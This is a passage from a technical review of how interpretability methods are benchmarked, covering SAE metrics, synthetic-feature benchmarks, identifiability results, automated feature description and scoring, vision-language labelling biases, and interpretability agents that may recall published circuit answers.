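The random SAE has the higher Coverage every time. Three arrows in a plane, pointing 120 degrees apart, illustrate how this is possible. We can reach any point in the plane by adding them in non-negative amounts, so they can rebuild every concept direction in it, whatever the concept. Random directions tend to spread out like this. Rocchi and colleagues prove a version of this effect under simplifying assumptions and conclude that high Coverage alone isn't sufficient evidence.

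Coverage can also penalise a correct SAE, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that the concept adds to the activations. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) and grass adds (1, 1), and an SAE learns exactly these two directions. A CBM that detects stripes has to cancel out the grass, which it can do with the weights (1, −1). The closest the SAE can get to these weights with non-negative coefficients is (1, 0), which has half their squared length, so the SAE's Coverage is only 0.5. This follows from the definition of Coverage and doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real networks.

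The problem affects the comparison between SAE types. With ResNet-50 on CUB, basic and JumpReLU SAEs had the highest Coverage, about 0.73, and Rocchi and colleagues judge these two types best aligned with the CBM. But with ViT-B/16, an SAE with random weights had a Coverage of 0.75, higher than all six trained types. R² supports their judgement better, because basic and JumpReLU SAEs also had the highest R² on CUB with all three networks. The margins in R² should still be compared with a random baseline, since the random SAE already has an R² of 0.85 on ResNet-50.

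Rocchi and colleagues call their reference CBM a "partial sanity check" rather than ground truth, because its concepts depend on the chosen vocabulary and on limited annotations. For example, a CBM trained on CUB's usual species-level labels could learn a "curved beak" direction that partly represents the species.

They also replaced the reference CBM with a random one, which lowered all the measures, so the agreement doesn't come only from the shared geometry and the human labels contribute something. Other kinds of CBM led to similar conclusions, but this is weaker evidence because those CBMs also represent each concept as a direction in the same activations. If the network represents a concept as a curve, a CBM and an SAE may both reduce it to the same straight direction.

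### Artificial activations with known features

A benchmark builder can know the true features by inventing them. The standard version of SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature is a fixed direction d_i, and each artificial activation is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where c_i is the strength of feature i, usually zero, and b is a constant vector. On average 34 features are active at once. This is the linear representation hypothesis written as a recipe for data.

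Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the data difficult in other ways. Some features are common, but most are rare. They arrange 10,880 of the features in trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. Other features tend to occur together. The directions also overlap, because 768 dimensions can't hold 16,384 directions all at right angles to each other.

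They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 features, since real SAEs are probably also too small for the number of features in a language model. To score an SAE, they pair each of its directions with a different true direction and average the cosine similarities. They call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They also compute an F1 score, which measures whether each SAE feature is active on the right inputs.

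None of the five SAE types tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations from several nested subsets of their features, had the best MCC and F1 but relatively poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, reconstructed the activations well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. This is direct evidence that low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. Researchers can't get this evidence from a real language model.

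### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Chanin used the same artificial data in a May 2026 audit of SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks for language models. The audit covers six of its metrics:

- sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, in five datasets
- sae-probes does the same with 113 datasets and a more careful way of training the classifiers
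- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) deletes the SAE features that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and checks that classifiers for other professions suffer less
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE features for gender are deleted
- automated interpretation, applied to SAE features, checks how well a language model can predict from the descriptions when each feature is active
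- RAVEL tests whether changing SAE features can alter one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, without altering others

In his first test, Chanin measured noise by scoring the same SAE, from Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, single runs of two SAEs must differ by about 3.93s before we can be 95% confident that one SAE is better. For sae-probes with five features per classifier, this threshold is 0.008. For TPP with 50 deleted features, it is 0.083 and the average score is 0.094, so single runs are very weak evidence of which SAE is better.

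In the second test, Chanin trained four very different SAEs and scored 28 snapshots of each over the course of training. With 500 deleted features, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten deletions. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were two settings of sae-probes and one RAVEL score.

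These tests can't establish that a score measures the right thing, because a repeatable score may still be irrelevant. For the third test, Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven sparsity levels. He added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect "oracle" built from the first 4,096 true features. He made artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks and checked whether their scores rose with MCC and F1.

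SynthSAEBench orders its features from most to least frequent, and Chanin assumes that a 4,096-feature SAE learns roughly the first 4,096. Tasks about the remaining features serve as a control, because a high score on features the SAE hasn't learned would be suspicious. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The setting is the number of SAE features in each classifier for probing, and the number of deleted features for TPP and SCR.

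| Metric and setting | Features the SAE should track | Control features |
|---|---|---|
| probing, 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| probing, 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| probing, 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 100 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 100 | −0.15 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

(The probing rows are for tasks about single features.)

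TPP is unrelated to MCC at its standard setting of ten deletions and tracks the control features better than the ones it should track. With ten deletions, SCR scored the perfect oracle lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the metric otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. Its correlation with MCC also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic model within reasonable limits. With more deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

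Probing did best overall, and sae-probes is the most reliable metric in the audit. It beats ordinary sparse probing mainly because it has less noise and is better at distinguishing similar SAEs on a real model. The evidence that it tracks the true features is indirect, because artificial activations contain no language. Chanin therefore couldn't use the 113 datasets and instead made 92 tasks that involved detecting whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was active. The third test couldn't cover automated interpretation or RAVEL, which also need real language.

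Probing accuracy also reaches its ceiling long before the SAE is good. With 16 features per classifier, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on the single-feature tasks, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing ignores the SAE's decoder, too. When Chanin shuffled the directions in a real SAE's decoder, so that each feature added the wrong direction to the activations, its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. One RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell almost to zero. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour through its features should therefore pair sae-probes with a metric that uses the decoder, and RAVEL seems the better candidate.

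### What linear data can and can't establish

SynthSAEBench resembles the study of shunt scans in which the reference standard could only make the scans look better than they were, yet they still did badly. Its data have the form that an SAE assumes, so the geometry can't explain an SAE's failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accordingly describe SynthSAEBench as "a controlled lower-bound test". The failures of the TPP and SCR metrics are convincing for the same reason, because they occurred on features that really are separate directions. Both metrics also declined during training on Gemma-2-2B, a result that doesn't depend on artificial data.

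A good result is much less conclusive. If a new SAE recovered all the features in SynthSAEBench, we would know that it can find directions under these conditions of sparsity and overlap, but not whether it can find a curved concept, such as the circle for days of the week. Likewise, the correlation between probing and MCC is evidence that probing tracks quality when the concepts are linear. Chanin's tasks about combinations of features widen the evidence a little, since a combination is not one direction, but the features in it still are. He describes generalising the results to other kinds of ground truth as open work.

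Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their benchmark transfer to real models, because it reproduces several patterns that researchers have seen in SAEs for those models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on both SAEBench and the artificial data despite poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that the artificial data are realistic. It can't show whether real concepts are linear, because nonlinear concepts could produce the same patterns and because some of the real-model evidence comes from SAEBench, two of whose metrics Chanin later rejected.

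Linear data may even affect which type of SAE scores best. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that different types of SAE build in different assumptions about how concepts are arranged. In a basic ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these types work best if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE always activates the same number of features. It can separate concepts that point at different angles, but it works poorly if some concepts need one dimension and others need several.

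When Hindupur and colleagues broke these assumptions, first in toy data and then in real activations, the SAEs missed the concepts that didn't fit them. SpaDE, a new type of SAE they designed for such concepts, found some of them. TopK can't fail in this way on a benchmark where every concept has exactly one dimension, so a ranking based on that benchmark may not hold for other data.

Methods other than SAEs can also describe activations as combinations of parts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions, where a concept's strength can grow without limit, with methods that treat them as points, where every reconstructed activation lies somewhere between a few of those points. A reference made of directions would be an awkward way to judge a method that uses points.

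### Scoring methods that assume different shapes

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, avoid choosing a reference shape. Their benchmark, MAxBench, covers concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week. Each method first proposes a region of activation space for the concept, which may be a line, a flat subspace, a cloud or a curve. The evaluator then takes random points from that region and mixes them into a language model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts:

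new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × sampled point

where α controls the strength of the change. If the region represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and many different ones. A language model judges whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent and whether it still follows the prompt. A fourth score measures how varied the animals are. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the MAxBench score is their harmonic mean, which one low value is enough to pull down.

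Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods on six concepts and four language models. These are some of the results for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B:

| Method | Region it proposes | MAxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| difference in means, one direction | line through the origin | 1.04 |
| SAE | span of several directions through the origin | 0.99 |
| mixture of factor analysers | one of several clouds | 1.40 |
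| PCA | flat subspace around the concept's mean | 1.58 |
| difference in means, pairs of instances | flat subspace around the concept's mean | 1.59 |
| random points around the concept's mean | none learned | 1.39 |
| asking for the concept in the prompt | none | 0.98 |

The subspaces have more dimensions than a single direction and are centred on the concept's average activation instead of the origin, so their higher scores don't necessarily show that single directions are too simple for these concepts. The centring seems to matter more, since subspace methods scored much worse without it, while varying the number of dimensions between 1 and 16 made little difference. Even random points around the mean beat the SAE and the single direction on Gemma-3-1B, though they did substantially worse on the other three models.

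How MAxBench changes activations probably contributes to this. It pulls the old activation towards a sampled point, so a method has to specify where the concept lies. Researchers more often add a single direction to the existing activation, which needs no location. Appapogu and colleagues tried that and found the answers kept returning to the same few instances, which would have lowered the variety score. Their choice to pull towards a point is defensible, but it means the benchmark isn't completely neutral between geometries.

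One method fits a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. On Gemma-3-27B it scored 1.93, compared with 1.84 for the best flat subspace. The two were nearly tied on Qwen-3.5-4B, at 1.73 and 1.72, and the flat subspace was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.81 to 1.71. The SAEs scored between 0.54 and 1.40 on these models. The curve therefore has no consistent advantage over a flat subspace, perhaps because a circle lies in a plane and most points near it still make the model produce text about days. The curve method also works only for concepts with a natural order, so it wasn't used for animals or countries.

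No method consistently beat a prompt that simply asked for the concept. This limits their practical value for steering, but it doesn't show which shape is right, because prompting involves no assumption about shape.

### When concepts can be recovered without labels

MAxBench can show that a region produces text about animals, but that doesn't establish whether a method could ever find the original concepts from activations alone. A concept is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions leave only one possible answer. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions under which concepts are identifiable.

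They imagine that K underlying concepts with values z generate each image, and that a network encodes the image as K activations e. A method produces a matrix M of concept directions, and it succeeds if the values in Me are the original values z, apart from their order and scale. For this to be possible, they require

e = Dz

where D is a fixed invertible matrix. In other words, the network must encode the concepts linearly, and there must be as many dimensions as concepts.

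Linearity alone isn't enough. Suppose two independent concepts have bell-shaped distributions of equal width. If we plot their values against each other, we get a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so nothing in the data reveals the original axes. Any method that recovers concepts needs a further assumption to rule out the alternatives. Leemann and colleagues state the extra conditions for four methods:

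| Method | Extra condition |
|---|---|
| PCA | the concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts, and lie at right angles in the activations |
| independent component analysis (ICA) | the concepts are independent, and at most one has a bell-shaped distribution |
| disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | small changes to different concepts affect different pixels |
| independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | small changes to different concepts alter the image in mathematically perpendicular ways, and their relative sizes vary between images |

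The paper's own methods, DMA and IMA, allow concepts to be correlated, as wing colour and head colour are in birds, but they also need a network that ignores image changes unrelated to the concepts. IMA's condition on relative sizes excludes cases like a sky made of "left" and "right" parts, which a method could just as well divide into "upper" and "lower".

On artificial images that met the conditions exactly, DMA recovered the concepts perfectly in one dataset and IMA in the other, and each failed where its conditions didn't hold, as the theory predicts. Leemann and colleagues then tested the methods on rendered scenes with correlated properties, such as floor and background colour, using four types of autoencoder. In 11 of 12 cases, DMA or IMA matched the known properties better than PCA, ICA or the autoencoder's own axes.

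However, the ranking depended on the data. In a small classifier trained on uncorrelated properties, ICA scored 0.65 out of 1 and DMA scored 0.37. At one strong level of correlation, DMA scored 0.41 and ICA scored 0.31. ICA will therefore tend to score higher on benchmarks with independent concepts, and DMA on benchmarks with correlated concepts, even if all the concepts are linear. So a benchmark and a method can share an assumption about how concepts are distributed, as well as the assumption that they are linear.

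These proofs don't carry over directly to SAEs, which are used to find many more concepts than there are dimensions. The usual extra assumption is sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features if they are so sparse that nearly always at most one is active at a time. The proof also assumes that the SAE has at least as many features as the data and that the true directions don't reinforce one another. SynthSAEBench is well outside these conditions, because it has 34 active features on average and its SAEs have a quarter as many features as the data, so it isn't surprising that no SAE recovers its features perfectly.

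Other results allow more than one active feature but restrict the directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that sparse features generally have no unique solution unless the dictionary meets a condition such as low similarity between directions, and that whether real SAEs learn such dictionaries is poorly understood. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that sparse dictionary learning can recover individual concepts in one setting, where the concepts determine the labels, are sparse and meet a similar condition. They also consider networks with too few dimensions for their concepts, where recovery generally fails and the encoding becomes nonlinear. A linear reference leaves out this case.

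SAEs often learn different features from one training run to the next. Chanin cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE with a different random seed. If a benchmark used one of those runs as its reference, the other would lose points for most of its features, even if it reconstructed the activations equally well.

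## Labels written by language and vision-language models

A language model can label concepts without assuming anything about their shape in activation space, because it judges the text or image directly. MAxBench could therefore compare lines with curves. But language models also name most of the features that researchers discover, so the model that names a feature may be the same one that checks whether the name fits, or the two may have been trained on much the same text.

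### Automated interpretation step by step

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure for SAE features:

1. They run 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text through the network and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, they select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the tokens that activate it.
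3. A language model, the writer, describes in a sentence or so what the excerpts have in common.
4. A language model, the scorer, receives this description and other excerpts, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
5. They compare the predictions with the real activations.

In their illustration, a feature responds to phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

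The last two steps come in several versions. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In detection, the scorer predicts only whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

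To check these scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a score based on text similarity and 0.34 for one based on how predictable a description makes an excerpt.

The real activations limit how circular this procedure can be. If a feature responds to recipes and the writer labels it "legal text", a scorer that applies the description correctly will predict the wrong excerpts, even if it is the same model as the writer. A bad description can still get a good score if the test excerpts are too easy, or if the scorer misjudges exactly the excerpts where the description is wrong.

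### Testing on the examples that produced the description

Suppose a feature responds to any mention of returning, but its strongest activations all come from excerpts of football reports. A language model shown these excerpts labels the feature "players returning from injury". The label would look nearly perfect if it were tested on the same excerpts.

New excerpts aren't enough if they also come from the top of the activation range, since most of those would be about football too. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were good at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but missed more of the weaker activations. They point out that a test on only the strongest examples would hide this. They test with ten excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, plus 100 that don't activate the feature.

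Many studies save money with top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test inputs activate the unit strongly and the other half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs of each kind. Their extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels for a concept by adding wrong ones, which should lower the score. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units when they sampled evenly from the whole dataset, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling.

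This is because the random half rarely contains a difficult case. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description is twice as broad as its feature and also fits another 0.01% of contexts, in which the feature is inactive. The chance that 25 random excerpts include at least one of these contexts is about 0.25%. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some of OpenAI's neuron descriptions had very high simulation scores but fairly low F1 scores.

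### One model as writer and scorer

A model that scores its own descriptions may apply them more accurately than anyone else would. Suppose it writes "legal text" for a feature that responds to contracts and website terms of service. When scoring, it might apply the phrase to both, while a person might think only of contracts. The score would then be accurate for that model but too high for a human reader.

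Some evidence suggests that this effect is small. When Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same set of descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, although Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Descriptions written by Llama, Claude and a person also scored about equally well. However, each model could still tend to give its own wording higher scores, which could be measured by having each model score both its own descriptions and the other's.

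In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text written by a larger language model, then had language models judge the students' answers. The judges favoured students whose training text came from the judge itself, a model with a direct line of descent to the judge, or a member of the same family. The judges compared whole answers, so the effect may differ in size for concept labels. But a naming model trained on GPT-4o's descriptions and scored by GPT-4o would have this kind of relationship with its scorer, even though the two models have different names.

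### Two models with the same blind spots

Choosing unrelated models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Suppose a feature responds to texts about women and also to texts about nurses of either sex, and the writer labels it "women". If the scorer tends to treat nurses as women, it will predict that a text about a male nurse activates the feature. The feature does activate, so the prediction counts as correct and the description looks better than it is. The same thing happens with the bear in the six-animal example, except that here the scorer shares its error with the network under study. Both are language models and may have learned the same association from similar text.

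*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when from different companies.

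The 60% figure means that most joint errors on that dataset would count as agreement. How much this inflates a score also depends on how often both models are wrong. The result for accurate models also complicates the advice to use the best available scorer. A better scorer makes fewer errors, which lowers the maximum possible inflation, but other good models may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

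### How much the pipeline changes the score

Even without any shared error, the choices in steps 1 to 4 can have a large effect. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one choice at a time:

- the corpus: a mixed web collection called the Pile, a cleaner one called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code
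- the draw: five random sets of ten excerpts, each taken from the feature's 100 strongest
- the writer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity. For purity, a language model rates whether each excerpt expresses the described concept. The score is high if the strongest activations fall on excerpts that do.

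They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the sum of the variance between features and the variance within each feature. It is close to 1 if features' scores stay the same when the choice changes, and close to 0 if a feature's score under one choice is almost no help in predicting its score under another. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

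| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| writer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The low values for the corpus are partly legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the low values for the draw, because all five sets come from the same strong examples of the same feature. On simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw does not predict its score on the next.

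van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE. All the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7%. The type mattered most for detection on Apertus, at 11%, but the corpus accounted for 50% there. They conclude that a difference between two SAE types, measured on one corpus with one draw, can't reliably be credited to the SAEs.

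That conclusion is stronger for individual features than for averages. A list of the "ten most interpretable features" from a single draw seems close to worthless, but most of the noise from the draw cancels out over a couple of hundred features. Average detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. Average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705, so two papers that use simulation on different corpora could report quite different averages for the same SAE.

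Fuzzing's poor results are surprising, because it agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The number of test examples may partly explain this. Paulo and colleagues generally used 200 excerpts per feature to compare ways of writing descriptions, whereas van der Ben and colleagues used about ten strongly activating excerpts, so their scores were bound to be noisy.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring in this study, wrote the labels by default and wrote the paraphrases, so the study can't show how much using the same model for writing and scoring inflates scores. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that the high reliability under paraphrasing may be overstated because of this overlap. They describe the test excerpts as held out, but they define both the writer's examples and the positive examples for detection as the feature's ten strongest excerpts. If these are the same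 ten, the detection scores are partly circular.

### Scoring features without descriptions

Evaluating a feature without a written description avoids the overlap between writer and scorer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with intruder detection, an old test from research on word meaning. The evaluator sees five short excerpts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. The active tokens are marked, and the intruder has a similar number of random marks. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the activation range, and the score averages over all ten tenths, so a feature can't score well on its strongest examples alone.

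Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be understandable without having a short name, as long as people can tell which examples belong to it. They took an intruder test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and picked out the example that didn't belong 65% of the time, or 78% among the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%.

They then gave the same task to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The correlations for description-based scores are lower, although the people and models in those studies had slightly different tasks. The features were mostly easier for people to interpret than for Claude, so there was little sign that Claude used patterns people can't see.

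The four larger language models' scores correlated slightly more with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84). Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could noise, because the models' scores were based on 100 prompts per feature and the human scores on only 10 to 20. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which roughly fits the spread of human scores, the difference in prompt numbers alone would account for most of the gap. In a smaller test, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

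Intruder detection can't fully replace automated interpretation. It measures whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, so it can be used to compare SAEs, but not to check whether a method has named a feature correctly. It still depends on a language model unless people do the task. Paulo and Belrose tried a version that needs less compute, which compares excerpts with a small text-similarity model, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48.

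### Concept labels for images

For images, the usual automatic labeller is a vision-language model such as CLIP. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) measured one of CLIP's weaknesses, its sensitivity to background. They cut 100 albatrosses out of photographs and pasted the same birds onto pictures of the ocean and of forests. The average CLIP similarity between the images and the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest. A benchmark that labelled every image above 0.265 an albatross would mislabel more of the birds in forests. A concept-discovery method that uses CLIP would tend to miss the same birds.

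*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such labels on CBMs. The CBMs tested replace human concept labels with the output of a vision-language model. Two designs use CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's description, and another uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around described objects. Debole and colleagues gave all of them the experts' list of concepts, so any disagreement comes from the labels and not the vocabulary.

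On some of the three datasets, the model-written labels differed noticeably from the experts' labels. The CBMs could still classify images correctly using poor concepts, so high accuracy on the final task did not guarantee that the concepts were right. Even accurate concepts could be flawed, because they could leak information about the class or mix in other concepts.

Debole and colleagues could detect these problems because they scored the CBMs against human labels. If the test labels had come from CLIP, a CBM trained to reproduce CLIP's judgements would have had the same advantage as method A in the six-animal example. Debole and colleagues didn't measure this, but it follows from how such CBMs learn.

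They measure concept accuracy with AUC rather than plain accuracy because many concepts are rare, but a rare concept can have a good AUC despite many false detections. For example, if only one of 100 images contains a necktie, an AUC of 0.95 means that about five images without a necktie rank above the one that has it.

### When two models write similar descriptions

Without human labels, a natural check is to see whether a second model agrees with the first. Choi and Lim checked the names of their SAE features this way. Their system trains an SAE on CLIP's activations and shows GPT-4o the five images that activate each feature most, with the inactive regions masked. GPT-4o then names what the images share in two or three words. Choi and Lim gave the same prompt to LLaVA-NeXT, another vision-language model. The average cosine similarity between the two models' names was 0.754 when they were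 embedded with CLIP's text encoder and 0.862 with one from OpenAI, which Choi and Lim describe as strong agreement.

In one of their four examples, both models answered "curtains". The other three pairs differ:

| GPT-4o's name | LLaVA-NeXT's name | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by OpenAI's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.76 | 0.88 |
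| red rooster | rooster | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The average pair of names is about as similar as "vehicles" and "convertible cars", which score slightly above average on both encoders. At most one of these two names can be right for a given feature, because "vehicles" covers far more than convertibles. Even "textured" and "knitted fringe", which have little in common, score 0.81 with OpenAI's encoder.

A similarity of 0.754 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated names would be. The test on ImageNet's output neurons suggests this baseline is high. Network Dissection's names had an average similarity to the correct class names of 0.69 with CLIP, but only 0.30 with a separate sentence encoder. Comparing 0.69 with 0.754 is rough, because the versions of CLIP may differ and the names are of different kinds.

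Both models also received the same five images and masks, so their labels could match because of something these images share, even if the feature responds to something else in the next fifty images. LLaVA models process images with a CLIP encoder, and CLIP was also both the network under study and the basis of one of the two evaluation measures. If CLIP confuses two kinds of object, the feature, one of its names and the similarity score could all reflect that confusion.

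van der Ben and colleagues found a related problem with text. Descriptions of the same feature stayed very similar across all their conditions while the scores changed a lot. Similar wording therefore can't establish that descriptions are equally good at predicting activations.

None of this undermines ConceptScope's main results, because Choi and Lim use the names only to make features readable, not to sort them into categories. They also tested how well single features detect concepts in six datasets that already had labels, which is much better evidence than the agreement between GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT.

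### Generated images leave labels missing

A benchmark builder can avoid labelling images by generating them, as CoSy does. The prompt then acts as the label. If the prompt is "striped", the generated images count as showing stripes, and all the ordinary photographs in the control set count as not showing them.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these labels are incomplete, because some of the ordinary photographs show stripes too. Suppose there are 100 generated images and 1,000 ordinary photographs, and 50 of the photographs show stripes, including five that show zebras. A neuron that detects stripes perfectly has an activation of 1 on every striped image and 0 on the rest. We can score two descriptions of it, "striped" and "zebra", each with its own 100 generated images. For comparison, the last two rows use labels that someone has completed by checking the ordinary photographs.

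| Labels and score | "striped" | "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| from prompts, AUC | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| from prompts, IoU | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| completed, AUC | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| completed, IoU | 1.00 | 0.70 |

When the labels come from prompts, the right description gets no credit for the 50 striped photographs, so it scores the same as one that is much too narrow. With complete labels, the two descriptions have clearly different IoU scores but nearly the same AUC.

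A few missing labels hardly affect CoSy's two scores, AUC and MAD, but for the same reason the scores can't reliably penalise a description that is too narrow. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of a concept's labels, CoSy's form of AUC fell for only 53% of units and MAD for 60%. A method that tends to answer "zebra" for stripes would therefore score only slightly lower on a benchmark of this kind.

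They suggest using generated images only to measure how often the concept activates the unit, and using existing data to measure how often the concept is present when the unit is active. People could do the second measurement. Alternatively, a model could check every image for the concept, which would fill in the missing labels but bring back the risk that the model makes the same errors as the methods.

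The image generator can also be biased. If its images nearly always show drakes on water, a neuron that responds to water will also respond to those images, and the description "drake" will wrongly score well. A naming method trained on similar images could make the same mistake.

### An overlap that didn't help

A method doesn't always benefit from sharing a source with a benchmark. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its list of concepts from language-model descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and texts that didn't. The benchmark tests how well different methods detect the concept in a model's activations or steer the model to write about it.

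The SAEs were not competitive on either task, although we might expect this list to favour them because every concept on it is one that an SAE feature supposedly represents. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and simple supervised methods, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept, did best at detection. Van der Ben and colleagues cite *AxBench* as part of the evidence that SAEs don't consistently beat simpler baselines.

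The overlap was in the choice of concepts, not in the labels for individual texts, which came from the instructions given to the language model that wrote the texts. If a feature's description was wrong, the SAE was tested on a concept that the feature didn't track, which lowered its score. The result would probably have been very different if the labels had come from SAE activations, because the SAEs would then have been right by definition.

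As with the shunt scans, the SAEs' poor result is more convincing because the overlap could be expected to help them. The result doesn't show that overlaps in the concept list are harmless in general. If the SAEs had scored highest, it would have been hard to tell how much of their lead came from the list.

### Agents that may remember the answers

Recent systems called interpretability agents do more than describe one feature at a time. They are language models that plan experiments on a network, run them and revise their hypotheses. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether it could reproduce published research on circuits, the groups of network components that carry out a particular task. The agent described each component's role, and a GPT-5 judge matched each description to one of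 the roles in the original paper.

The agent did fairly well on six published circuits. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go, did about equally well, even though the agent averaged 14 tool calls per component.

Both systems may have learned some of the answers in training. One of the six circuits completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the individual components and their roles without running any experiment. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised it. For at least one other circuit, Claude could guess much of the published explanation from the task alone.

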